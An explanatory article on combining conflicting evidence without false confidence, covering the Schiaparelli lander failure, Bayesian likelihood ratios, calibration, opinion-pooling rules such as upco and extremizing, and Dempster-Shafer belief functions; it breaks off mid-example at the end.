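# Combining conflicting evidence from many sources without false confidence

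## What does it mean for sources to conflict, and when is confidence false?

Doctors, engineers, intelligence analysts and scientists routinely combine evidence from several sources. A doctor weighs a scan against a blood test, a reviewer pools twenty drug trials, and a navigation computer merges readings from several instruments into one position. Statisticians and engineers have devised many formal methods for this, the best known being Bayesian statistics. The choice of method matters most when the sources disagree, because some methods then return an answer far more certain than the evidence justifies.

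A source is anything that reports on a question: a person, an instrument, a document, a piece of software. Sources conflict to the degree that they support answers that cannot all be true. False confidence is more certainty in a combined answer than the evidence behind it warrants. (The false confidence theorem, a result in statistics, uses the phrase in a narrower, technical sense.)

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli Mars lander to a conflict of this kind on 19 October 2016. The lander's gyroscopes measured its rotation, and its radar measured the distance to the ground. The software needed both to work out the height, because the radar measured along the craft's own axis, which might not point straight down. According to *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the official inquiry, the craft swung faster than the gyroscopes could measure when the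 parachute opened. The software kept adding up the maximum rate while a warning flag stayed on, and its estimate of the craft's orientation ended up about 165 degrees wrong, nearly upside down. The radar then came on and worked properly, but at 165 degrees from the vertical, a range of, say, 4 km comes out as 4 × cos 165°, or 3.9 km below the ground.

Neither instrument had broken, and the software correctly detected that their readings were inconsistent for more than five seconds. It was programmed to mix the readings anyway, because the engineers had reasoned that the craft could not land without the radar. Nobody had planned for a wrong orientation. The negative height met the condition for releasing the parachute, which no later reading could undo. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the craft fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at an estimated 540 km/h, according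 to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

### The basic terms

Suppose the hypothesis (a candidate answer to the question) is that a simplified lander is low enough to drop its parachute. Its prior probability, before any reading arrives, is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An altimeter reads "low" in 95% of cases when the craft is low and 5% when it is high. The likelihood ratio of a "low" reading is how many times more probable that reading is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, here 95/5 = 19. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the ratio for a test of this kind as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Under Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the reading, 1/4 × 19 = 4.75, which correspond to a posterior probability of 83%.

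A high likelihood ratio does not guarantee a high posterior. In the encyclopedia's example, a randomly chosen American had a 0.9% chance of dying during 2000. Being 75 or older has a likelihood ratio of about 10 for dying that year, but it raises the chance only to 8.2%.

Now we add a second altimeter that is as accurate as the first. The two are conditionally independent if someone who already knows the true height would learn nothing about one reading from the other. Both are then wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If they shared a faulty power supply, they would fail together far more often. Conditional independence lets us multiply the ratios. Two "low" readings give odds of 1/4 × 19 × 19, or about 90 to 1, which is a posterior of 98.9%. If the second altimeter reads "high" instead, its ratio is 1/19, which cancels the first, and the posterior is 20% again.

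That 20% is the same figure a pilot would have had without looking at either instrument. The encyclopedia distinguishes total evidence from net evidence, the amount by which the case for a hypothesis exceeds the case against it. Here the two readings are strong but opposed, so they leave the net evidence unchanged. A pilot who sees only "20%" cannot tell whether there were no readings or two that contradict each other, and the difference is worth knowing before an irreversible step.

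A method is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 claims it gives a 90% probability, about 90 should be true. Software is often poorly calibrated. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested 11 commercial AI models that return probabilities over a fixed set of options, and 7 were overconfident on average. A method can also be well calibrated overall but overconfident when sources conflict. Suppose a method answers "90%" in 1,000 cases. In 900 of them the sources agree, and it is right 855 times. In the other 100 they conflict, and it is right 45 times. It is right 900 times in total, so its calibration looks perfect, even though it is right only half as often as it claims when sources conflict. Anyone checking a method for false confidence therefore has to look at the conflicting cases separately.

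### Why sources disagree

The simplest cause of conflict is chance error. The two altimeters above disagree in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases even when both are working properly, so the right response is to keep both and take another reading. A third, conditionally independent altimeter would move the posterior from 20% to 83% if it read "low", or to 1.3% if it read "high".

More readings are little use when one source is unreliable. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, met such a case while testing MUNIN, a network of probabilities for medical diagnosis. They had devised a conflict score that compares how probable the findings are together with how probable they would be if they were unrelated:

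conflict = log₂ [P(x) × P(y) / P(x and y)]

A positive score means that the findings fit together worse than unrelated findings would. The model's builder supplied values for a healthy muscle and got a score of 23.3, which means that, under the model, the combination was about ten million times less likely than if the findings were unrelated. The builder had given one value as 200 microvolts instead of 540, and correcting it lowered the score to −1.5.

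The response there was to repair the source. Where that is impossible, an analyst can drop the source or discount it, weakening its report in proportion to the doubt about it. When a source has no track record, Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, proposes judging its reliability by how much it conflicts with the others. That can work with many sources, but with only two, as on Schiaparelli, the conflict is the same whichever is wrong, so it can't show which one to discount.

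Bad sources can also go unnoticed because nothing conflicts with them. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* examined 4,095 meta-analyses (calculations that pool the results of several studies) that included retracted trials. In 205 of them, every study had been retracted, so there were no sound trials whose results could conflict with the retracted ones.

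A third cause of conflict is that the sources answer different questions. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, searched the web for "When did Toyota first come?" and got 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles covered different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. Averaging the dates gives 1942, which answers none of the questions. Discounting the sources would be just as wrong, since every one may be accurate. Martin's rule is not to combine such sources at all. They need to be sorted instead, and the conflict between them can help. *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (2013) describes grouping sensor reports by the object they seem to concern until the conflict within each group falls to a tolerable level.

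Finally, the true answer may be missing from the list of hypotheses. Jensen and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Mr. Holmes, whose burglar alarm goes off while the seismometer in his house shows no vibration. His model contains two causes, burglars and earthquakes, and with either one alone the seismometer stays still only 1% of the time. Their score for the pair of findings is 4.5, which means that the combination is about 23 times less likely under the model than it would be if the findings were independent. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't reveal this problem, because it only returns new probabilities for burglary and earthquake. If Holmes adds a flood as a third cause, with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, the two findings raise that probability to roughly 5%, and heavy rain outside raises it to 84%.

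*Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 2013) gives the algebra behind this and warns that a diagnostic system may confidently misdiagnose a patient whose disease it does not include. Suppose a doctor is 99% sure that the list of diseases is complete. The test results have a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the disease is on the list and 1 in 10 if it is not. The odds that the disease is off the list are then 1/99 × 1,000, or about 10 to 1. A program confined to the list would still divide 100% of the probability among the listed diseases, and might give one of them nearly all of it.

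In practice, nobody can calculate the "1 in 10" without knowing what is missing. MUNIN's builders added an "other" entry to their lists, and had to tune its probabilities by feeding the network conflicting data. Improbable findings may also come from a rare case that the model covers, and *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (2013) calls it very difficult to distinguish such a case from a missing hypothesis. A high conflict score is therefore a reason to look for further hypotheses, and to hold back the verdict if the stakes are high, but it does not show that the list is incomplete.

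Evidence from web search suggests that when sources conflict, the cause is often something other than a bad source, though people tend to suspect one first. Cattan and colleagues had trained annotators read the results of 458 queries, and 297 showed some kind of disagreement. In 115 of these, the answers were compatible because they concerned different things or circumstances. In 62, some pages were out of date, which is much like answering the question for an earlier date. Another 115 involved matters of opinion or unsettled research, where the honest response is to describe the dispute. Only 5 involved misinformation. The researchers chose queries likely to produce disagreement, so these proportions don't represent the web at large, and search engines already filter out many bad pages.

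Knowing why sources conflict helps a language model respond appropriately. Khatri and colleagues cite a gain of about 24 percentage points in appropriate responses when a model receives the correct type of conflict along with the documents. Identifying the type is harder, and the best system they tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, named it correctly in 70.0% of cases.

### Three routes to false confidence

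The first route to false confidence is counting the same information twice. If someone copies the altimeter's "low" reading into a second log, and the software treats the copy as a new source, the posterior rises from 83% to 98.9%. About 17 of every 100 claims made this way will be false, when the posterior implies about 1. If there is also one independent "high" reading, counting the "low" reading twice gives 83%, where the correct figure is 20%. Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997) collected the published trials of ondansetron, a drug against nausea after surgery, for *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*. They found that 17% of the trials were covert duplicates, none of which referred to the original, and that 28% of the patient data was duplicated. Including the duplicates overstated the drug's efficacy by 23%. Trials with larger effects were more likely to appear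 twice, so the duplication biased the estimate as well as making it look more precise.

Rescaling can hide a conflict between sources. Most methods end by dividing all the numbers by their total so that they add up to 100%, which discards the total and, with it, the information about how badly the reports fit the hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses have equal priors. In one case, the reports have a probability of 90% under the first hypothesis and 0.9% under the second. In another, the probabilities are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. After division, both cases give the first hypothesis 99%, although in the second case neither hypothesis accounts for what the sources reported. Martin makes the same complaint about Dempster's rule, a method of combining evidence whose division step hides the conflict. The best-known example of this problem is Zadeh's patient, whose two doctors disagree almost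 completely but whose combined diagnosis is certain.

Reporting an average without the spread is the most common of the three mistakes in everyday life, or at least the easiest to make. Altimeters reading 3.9 and 4.1 km average 4 km, and so do altimeters reading 0.5 and 7.5 km. If the parachute should be released at 1 km, both readings in the first pair show that it is too early. In the second pair, one reading puts the craft below the release height, and the average hides this. Similarly, a proportion doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. The encyclopedia describes an urn from which 1,000 draws have produced 750 red balls, so 75% is a reasonable probability for red. Three reds in four draws would also suggest 75%. By the usual rule of two standard errors, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 draws and about 43 with four.

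### Too much caution

Never being confident avoids false confidence, but it also means withholding correct answers. Suppose ten conditionally independent altimeters are each right 95% of the time, and a rule withholds the answer whenever any of them disagree. The rule would withhold an answer in 40% of cases, but half or more of the altimeters would be wrong in fewer than 1 case in 10,000, so nearly every withheld answer would have been correct.

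The same mistake is possible with documents. One page may say that the Titanic set sail on 10 April 1912, and another may say only that it sailed in April 1912. Cattan and colleagues count such pages as agreeing and call for a direct answer with no added uncertainty.

Schiaparelli could also have failed this way. Its engineers had planned only for radar faults, so a more cautious program built on the same assumption would have discarded the radar, which was the good source, when the comparison failed. Tolker-Nielsen's board believed that the craft might still have landed after the gyroscope error, for instance by using the radar to correct its orientation.

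## How does Bayesian reasoning combine opinions that disagree?

The calculation in which two altimeters cancelled each other extends to any number of reports, with a likelihood ratio (LR) for each one:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Multiplying the ratios is valid when the reports are conditionally independent, because the probability of all the reports, given the true answer, is then the product of their separate probabilities. Dividing the product for "true" by the product for "false" gives the product of the ratios.

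The final product can hide a great deal of conflict. Suppose a craft carries 20 altimeters, each right 95% of the time, and the prior probability that the craft is low is 50%. Eleven read "low" and nine read "high". Nine readings on each side cancel, which leaves two "low" readings and odds of 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, or 99.7%. The result would be the same if the craft had only two altimeters and both read "low". Yet if each altimeter really were right 95% of the time, nine or more would be wrong only about once in five million descents, so the split is a strong reason to suspect the altimeters. The formula can't account for this because it takes the 95% as given.

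### Treating reliability as unknown

A Bayesian can repair this by treating each source's reliability as another unknown to estimate. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues describe the general approach, called supra-Bayesian, in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*. Whoever combines the opinions treats them as observations, and needs to know how probable each set of opinions would be for each possible truth.

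For example, a yes/no question might have a prior of 50% and two sources, each reliable with probability 0.8. A reliable source is right 95% of the time, and an unreliable one guesses, so it is right half the time. If we don't know which kind a source is, its chance of being right is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

The two sources conflict when one is right and the other wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.2408. The probability that they conflict and the first source is reliable is 0.8 × (0.95 × 0.14 + 0.05 × 0.86) = 0.1408, where the two terms in parentheses cover the first source being right and being wrong. Dividing 0.1408 by 0.2408 gives 0.58, so a single conflict lowers trust in the first source from 0.8 to 0.58. By symmetry, trust in the second falls equally far. If the sources agree, the same calculation gives 0.6592/0.7592, so trust in each rises to 0.87.

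After a conflict, the probability of "yes" is still 50%, as it was with the plain altimeters, but the model also updates its estimates of the sources' reliability. The chance that both are reliable falls from 64% to 25%. There is a 66% chance that exactly one is reliable, which is a good reason to find out which. If a reliable source stays reliable, the conflict also affects later questions. When two untested sources both answer "yes", the probability of "yes" is 97.4%. It is 93.7% if they conflicted on an earlier question and 98.3% if they agreed on it.

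In this model, a disagreement can also reduce trust in just one side. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) retell an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a colleague named Harry denies that 2 + 2 = 4. Lackey argues that the denial is evidence about Harry, not about arithmetic. With the numbers above, a reliable source would deny an obvious truth 5% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time, so the probability that Harry is reliable falls from 0.8 to 0.04/0.14, or about 0.29. Confidence in the sum hardly changes because the prior was so close to 1.

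These results all depend on what we assume unreliable sources do. Suppose they always answer "yes" instead of guessing. A "no" can then only come from a reliable source, so a conflict lowers the probability of "yes" from 50% to 17%. The reports are identical in both versions, so a single conflict can't show which version is right. Dietrich and List (2014) raise the general objection in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that it is unclear where such a rich model could come from, or how a group could agree on it.

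The assumption that sources fail separately matters just as much. If each of the 20 altimeters has its own 20% chance of being a guesser, the split of 11 to 9 still gives 97.4%, the same as two that agree. Adding reliability variables hasn't solved the original problem, since only the difference between the two counts matters. Now suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the whole batch is worthless, and that otherwise every altimeter is right 95% of the time. An 11–9 split is so much more probable from a worthless batch that the posterior is almost exactly 50%. A model can only discover a kind of failure that somebody has put into it. (Heavy-tailed models apply the same idea to measurements with error bars.)

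### Pooling finished probabilities

Often the likelihood ratios are unknown, and the sources supply only their conclusions. One expert gives a 90% probability and another gives 10%, and someone has to turn the two into one figure. Dietrich and List compare three formulas for doing so. For two opinions p and q on a yes/no question, they are:

linear pooling = (p + q) / 2

geometric pooling = √(pq) / [√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))]

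multiplicative pooling = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Philosophers also call the last formula upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", where a credence is a degree of belief. In terms of odds, upco multiplies the two odds, and geometric pooling takes the square root of that product. With more than two possible answers, both rules combine the probabilities for each answer, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Linear and geometric pooling can also give better sources more weight, as long as the weights add up to 1.

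| Opinions | Linear | Geometric | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 and 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.768 | 0.917 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three rules give the same answer only for the last pair, where they return 0.5. They would also return 0.5 for two people who both said 0.5 because they knew nothing, so the result doesn't show that the opinions conflicted. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, prove that all three rules give more than 0.5 exactly when the two opinions add up to more than 1. A test that only counts correct yes/no decisions at a threshold of 0.5 will therefore miss the differences between the rules, even though 0.9 and 0.988 imply error rates of 1 in 10 and about 1 in 80.

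Upco gives the same result as Bayes' theorem when the prior is 50% and the evidence behind the two opinions is conditionally independent. The odds each expert reports then equal the likelihood ratio of that expert's evidence. With any other prior, each opinion already includes the prior, so multiplying the odds counts it twice. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and two doctors who have run different tests each arrive at 50%. Upco returns 50%. But moving a patient from 10% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 9, so the two tests together give odds of 1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9 to 1, or 90%. Tammet and colleagues correct this by multiplying the combined odds by (1 − prior)/prior, which requires knowing the prior the experts started from.

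### What should pooling preserve?

Since so many formulas are possible, much of the literature starts with the properties a good pooling rule ought to have, called axioms, and works backwards to the formulas. Unanimity preservation requires that if everyone holds the same opinions, the group holds them too. Eventwise independence requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List give two practical reasons for wanting eventwise independence. It lets a panel deal with one event at a time, and it prevents anyone from changing the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda.

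When there are more than two possible states of the world, only linear pooling has both properties. Geometric pooling and upco lack the second. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give "no rain" a probability of 1/2. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives heavy rain 1/3 and light rain 1/6. Pooling over the three outcomes gives "no rain" 51% under the geometric rule and 69% under upco, but pooling over only "rain" and "no rain" gives 50% under both. The 69% is correct if the two forecasters have separate evidence and the prior was even across the three outcomes. The first forecaster's evidence makes heavy rain less likely and the second's makes light rain less likely, so combining them raises the probability of "no rain".

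A third axiom, external Bayesianity, requires that when everyone receives the same new information, updating the opinions and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Suppose the opinions are 0.9 and 0.1, and both people then read a report with a likelihood ratio of 9. If they pool first, every rule gives 0.5, and the report raises this to 0.9. If they update first, their opinions become 0.988 and 0.5. Geometric pooling again gives 0.9, but linear pooling gives 0.744 and upco gives 0.988. Dietrich and List point out that a rule that fails this test is open to manipulation, since someone can change the outcome by choosing when to disclose a fact.

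Elkin and Pettigrew nevertheless list upco among the rules that satisfy the axiom, because their version covers only events that people learn for certain and that were already on the agenda. Learning such an event multiplies the weight of each state of the world by 1 or 0, and doing so twice has the same effect as doing it once. Upco double counts only evidence that leaves some doubt.

Linear pooling fails even the narrower version, except when one person's opinion gets all the weight. So no method that uses more than one person's opinion has all three properties. Elkin and Pettigrew don't think this is a disaster for averaging, and they give the example of two equally expert people at a horse race. Daniel thought it likely that a horse called Sugar had won the day before, and Fang thought it unlikely. They then read that Sugar won. Daniel has now shown better judgment and arguably deserves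 more weight, but the axiom keeps the weights fixed. If Daniel had given the win 80% and Fang 20%, updating the average by Bayes' theorem has the same effect as raising Daniel's weight from 0.5 to 0.8. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) proposes a weaker axiom, which linear pooling satisfies. It requires pooling and updating to give the same result in either order only when the experts had agreed on how probable the new event was.

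When experts disagree, averaging their probabilities can also create a strong correlation between events that they all consider unrelated. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 0.9, another gives each of them 0.1, and both think the events are unrelated. The average probability of each event is 0.5. The average probability that both happen is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, but it should be 0.25 if the events are unrelated. The correlation is partly reasonable, because if the first event happens, the first expert was probably the better judge, and that makes the second event more likely. Dietrich and List doubt that a rule has to preserve every judgment that events are unrelated, and they note that geometric and multiplicative pooling can't guarantee it either.

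### Shared or private information

Dietrich and List argue that the choice of rule should depend on what the opinions are based on. They contrast two extreme cases. In the first, everyone has the same information and differs only in how they interpret it. If they all arrive at 90%, the group should too, because no one has extra information to add. Unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity are both reasonable requirements here, and geometric pooling satisfies them.

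In the second case, each person has private information and they share only a common background. Three climate experts who each reach 90% from separate evidence, starting from a much lower prior, together have more evidence than any one of them, so the group's probability should be above 90%. The suitable axiom here is that when one person receives information, it should make no difference whether that person updates before the pooling or tells the whole group afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pooling rules have this property. A correction factor in the product allows for a prior other than 50%. In the example with the report, upco gave 0.988 because it counted one report twice. If the two people had read separate reports of equal strength, 0.988 would have been correct.

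Tammet and colleagues take an illustration from earlier work by the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Jonathan Weisberg. Two evaluations measure how often a model fails at a kind of task. One finds 12 failures in 20 tasks, the other finds 18 in 20, and each evaluator reports a probability distribution for the failure rate. Multiplying the distributions gives the one a single evaluator would have reached from 30 failures in 40 tasks, while the geometric pool gives the one they would have reached from 15 in 20. Both centre on roughly 75%, but the second is about 1.4 times as wide. The narrower distribution is right if the two evaluations used different tasks, but gives false confidence if they might have used the same ones.

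Real panels mostly fall between the extremes, because their members have read some of the same documents but also have some experience of their own. Dietrich and List accept that neither rule is correct in that case. Tammet and colleagues simulated two reports that each combined one shared observation with one private observation. They raised both odds to the same power, but even the best single power fell short of the correct answer because the right adjustment changed from case to case. Correcting for dependence takes some knowledge of what the sources have in common.

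A weighted average of the probabilities is the exact answer when a question has more than one possible meaning and nobody can find out which was meant. Tammet and colleagues describe a claim about "Cambridge" that has a probability of 0.3 if the question means the English city and 0.8 if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the probability that the claim is true is 0.55, which is the ordinary average. As with the Toyota dates, where the sources were answering different questions, it is better to sort the answers by question when that is possible. Dietrich and List's conclusion that averaging can be fair to the members but has no justification as a way of tracking the truth therefore seems too strong.

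Choosing the wrong rule can be expensive. Tammet and colleagues simulated bettors who divide their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the pooled probability, at even odds. When the two reports rested on independent evidence, a bettor who averaged them still made money, but after 100 rounds had only about 1/478 as much as one who used upco. In the "Cambridge" situation, a bettor who averaged would typically multiply the starting money by about 64 over 100 rounds, while one who used upco would lose more than four-fifths of it. The upco bettor would have done better by ignoring both reports and betting as if every claim had a 50% chance.

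### The case for upco

*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) defends upco with an argument about the order in which people hear opinions. A reader is 40% sure that Candidate X will win an election, then finds an equally well-informed columnist who is 80% sure. Upco gives 73%, while averaging gives 60%. The reader also has opinions that depend on this one, such as the chance that Candidate Y will win another seat. The standard way to revise them is Jeffrey conditionalization, in which the reader keeps the old probabilities for Y given that X wins and given that X loses, and weights them by the new probabilities of X winning and losing. A second columnist then gives Y a 60% chance, and the reader repeats the procedure.

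The reader's final probabilities shouldn't depend on which column they read first. Suppose the reader starts with a 30% probability that both candidates win, 10% that only X wins, 20% that only Y wins and 40% that neither does. With upco, the reader ends at 76% for X and 72% for Y in either order. With averaging, the reader ends at 59% for Y if the column about X comes first and 63% if it comes second.

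Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that guarantees this and meets four further conditions. First, when one opinion is 50%, raising the other must raise the result. Second, two opinions of 50% must give 50%. Third, small changes in an opinion must not make the result jump. Fourth, swapping the two opinions must make no difference. The first and third are hard to object to. The fourth fails whenever one person is better informed, as Pettigrew and Weisberg acknowledge. They offer upco as a substitute for full Bayesian updating when people lack the necessary priors or find the calculation too demanding.

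The second condition is open to question, because treating 50% as no evidence assumes a prior of 50%. The two doctors above started at 10%, so each one's estimate of 50% was a big rise, and together they should have reached 90%.

A more serious objection is that upco can count the same evidence twice, whatever the order of updating. If the reader and a columnist both reach 80% from the same opinion poll, upco gives 94%, just as it would if they had relied on two separate polls, because it uses only the two numbers. Pettigrew and Weisberg acknowledge that other facts, such as the evidence behind an opinion, could be relevant, and they claim only that upco is the right rule where their conditions are reasonable. *Updating on the evidence of others* describes how upco, for opinions about an objective chance, in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. This is appropriate only when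 that evidence is new to the reader.

### Can a group be more confident than all its members?

Some writers have proposed an axiom called boundedness, which requires the group's probability to lie between the lowest and highest individual opinions. Elkin and Pettigrew give two reasons for it: the opinions are themselves evidence of where the answer lies, and a group's estimates often fall on both sides of the truth. They also give a counterexample from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of the same dose. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, but surely the news should raise it. Upco raises it to 99.9%.

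Christensen is right that agreement should raise confidence, even when neither person has private information. Two doctors who have read the same chart can still catch each other's arithmetic mistakes. In Dietrich and List's first case, shared information was supposed to make unanimity preservation compelling. It does for people who never make mistakes in reasoning, but less so for real doctors. How much confidence should rise depends on how independent the possible mistakes are. Suppose the chart itself is wrong for 2% of patients, and both doctors then choose the same wrong dose. If their other errors are independent and their overall accuracies are still 97% and 96%, a dose they agree on has about a 97.9% chance of being right, which is higher than either doctor's own figure but well below 99.9%.

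Elkin and Pettigrew note that people may also agree on a claim because each person's private evidence supports it, even though their combined evidence refutes it. For example, two nurses are each asked whether a patient has had exactly one dose of a drug. Each nurse gave a dose and thinks there is a 10% chance that the other did too, so both are 90% sure that the answer is yes. Their combined evidence shows that the patient has had two doses. Linear and geometric pooling return 90%, and upco returns 98.8%. The nurses' evidence isn't conditionally independent, because if the patient had had exactly one dose, only one of them could have given it. A formula that uses only their two probabilities can't detect this, so the nurses would have to tell each other what they did.

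So a group may rationally be more confident than any member, and sometimes it should be. The opinions alone can't establish how much more.

### Why averages are underconfident

The doctors' 96.5% illustrates a general result. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove that a weighted average that gives weight to at least two different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. Such an average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are too far from 0 and 1. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Hora with an earlier proof for forecasts that spread probability over a range of values.

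Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident forecast even when the forecasters don't have independent evidence. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and one forecaster says 50% every day. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A second forecaster, also calibrated, says 90% on half of the days and 10% on the rest. The average is then 70% or 30%, but it rains on 90% of the days when the average is 70%, so the combined forecast is underconfident. According to *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, the underconfidence of linear pools tends to grow as the individual forecasts move further apart.

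The result assumes that the sources are calibrated. If they are overconfident, averaging may cancel the error. Suppose two sources with independent errors each give a probability of 90% but are right only 75% of the time, and the prior is 50%. When they agree, the correct odds are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%. The average and the geometric pool also give 90%, but upco gives 98.8%, which is far too confident. This may be one reason plain averages do fairly well in practice.

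Forecasters who want to correct the underconfidence push the average towards 0 or 1, a step known as extremizing. The simplest version works on the logarithm of the odds:

pooled log-odds = γ × (average of the individual log-odds)

With γ = 1 this is geometric pooling, and with γ equal to the number of sources it is upco. If three forecasters all say 70%, the group forecast is 70% with γ = 1, 78% with γ = 1.5 and 93% with γ = 3. Ranjan and Gneiting instead average the probabilities first and then apply a curve fitted to past results. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes a symmetrical form of this curve, which raises averages that are above 50% and lowers those that are below.

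There is evidence that extremizing works. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* summarises a study by Satopää and colleagues, who fitted γ to the data. On real forecasts, their method beat the mean, the median, the geometric pool and Ranjan and Gneiting's curve on the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the probabilities. It did so even though the forecasts didn't meet its statistical assumptions.

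The extremizing factor γ is an estimate of how much separate evidence the sources have and how over- or underconfident they are. If the prior was 50%, the right value for three forecasters is 3 if they worked independently and 1 if they all read the same briefing. A value fitted to one panel will create false confidence in another whose members share more of their information. When opinions split evenly and average exactly 50%, extremizing leaves the average unchanged for any γ.

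### Why a single zero is a veto

Multiplying probabilities also means that one source who is certain something is false overrides all the sources who think it likely. Suppose nine engineers each give a 90% probability that a seal has failed, and a tenth gives zero. The average is 81%, but Upco returns zero, and would do so even if nine hundred engineers disagreed with the tenth. Geometric pooling has the same flaw, and giving the tenth engineer a tiny weight doesn't help, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Zadeh's example, in which a patient's two doctors each rule out the other's preferred diagnosis, depends on the same effect.

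If the tenth engineer means the zero literally, the veto is correct. A literal zero implies evidence that could not exist if the seal had failed, and no number of other opinions should outweigh that. People seldom have such evidence. They say "zero" when they mean "very unlikely", or because a form has room for only two decimal places. Replacing the zero with a small number removes the veto, but the result then depends on which small number it is, and hardly anyone has enough experience to tell one in a million from one in a billion. If the tenth engineer says one in a million, upco gives a 99.7% probability that the seal has failed. If the engineer says one in a billion, upco gives 28%.

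The reliability model handles this better because it limits how much a single source can change the odds. Suppose the tenth engineer has a 0.8 probability of being reliable, in which case he or she is never wrong, and otherwise guesses. The probability that the engineer denies the failure is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if the seal has failed and 0.9 if it has not. The denial therefore divides the odds of failure by 9, however emphatic it is.

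Zeros from several sources can also eliminate every answer. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that upco keeps only the answers to which both people give some probability, and that it is undefined if there are none. In that case, the rescaling step divides zero by zero. Some programs then return 50%. Tammet and colleagues observe that this is a convention, not a result of the rule. A user would take the 50% for ordinary uncertainty, even though the sources completely contradict each other.

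## What did Zadeh's example show about Dempster's rule?

Bayesian methods need a probability for every answer, even from a source that has no basis for giving one. Dempster-Shafer theory lets a source leave part of its opinion undecided. Arthur Dempster published the mathematics in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, described a patient whose two doctors both consider a brain tumour very unlikely. Dempster's rule, which the theory uses to combine evidence, nevertheless turns their two opinions into certainty that the patient has a brain tumour.

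People still argue about Zadeh's example. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (2024) proposes a new combination method to avoid its result. Mercier (2022), in *On Zadeh's example in the Belief Function Theory*, calls it a misconception to use the example against Dempster's rule.

### Masses, belief and plausibility

Suppose a patient has exactly one of three conditions: meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. A scan can rule out a tumour but can't distinguish between the other two. The scan shows no tumour, and there is an 80% chance that the scanner was working. If it was broken, the scan provides no evidence about which condition the patient has.

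A probability distribution has to divide the 80% between meningitis and concussion, and the obvious choice is 40% each. But we would also use those numbers if hospital records showed that the two conditions were equally common in such patients, so the distribution doesn't show whether we know they are equally likely or know nothing about which is more likely.

A mass function makes the division unnecessary. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) defines it as a function that distributes one unit among sets of possible answers. Here, 0.8 goes to the set {meningitis, concussion}, and 0.2 goes to the whole list to cover the case where the scanner was broken. Two totals describe the support for any hypothesis. Its belief is the mass on sets entirely inside it, and its plausibility is the mass on all sets that overlap it.

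| Hypothesis | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0 | 1 |
| Concussion | 0 | 1 |
| Meningitis or concussion | 0.8 | 1 |
| Tumour | 0 | 0.2 |

The scan gives no reason to believe in meningitis specifically or to doubt it. Tchamova and Dezert (2012) write in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* that belief and plausibility are usually interpreted as the lower and upper bounds of an unknown probability.

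Someone who knows nothing about the patient puts all the mass on the whole list, so every condition has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. If they instead gave each condition an equal probability, meningitis would get 1/3, and splitting concussion into mild and severe would lower that to 1/4. The mass function gives meningitis the same belief and plausibility however finely we divide the list.

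### How Dempster's rule works

Dempster's rule takes every pair of sets, one from each source, and multiplies their masses. The product goes to whatever answers the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product counts as conflict, and the total of all such products is the conflict mass, K. The rule discards K and rescales the rest:

combined mass of a set = (sum of the products for pairs whose overlap is that set) / (1 − K)

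Suppose a blood test on the same patient points to a tumour, but there is a 50% chance that the laboratory contaminated the sample, which would make the result meaningless. The test then puts 0.5 on {tumour} and 0.5 on the whole list. The products with the scan are:

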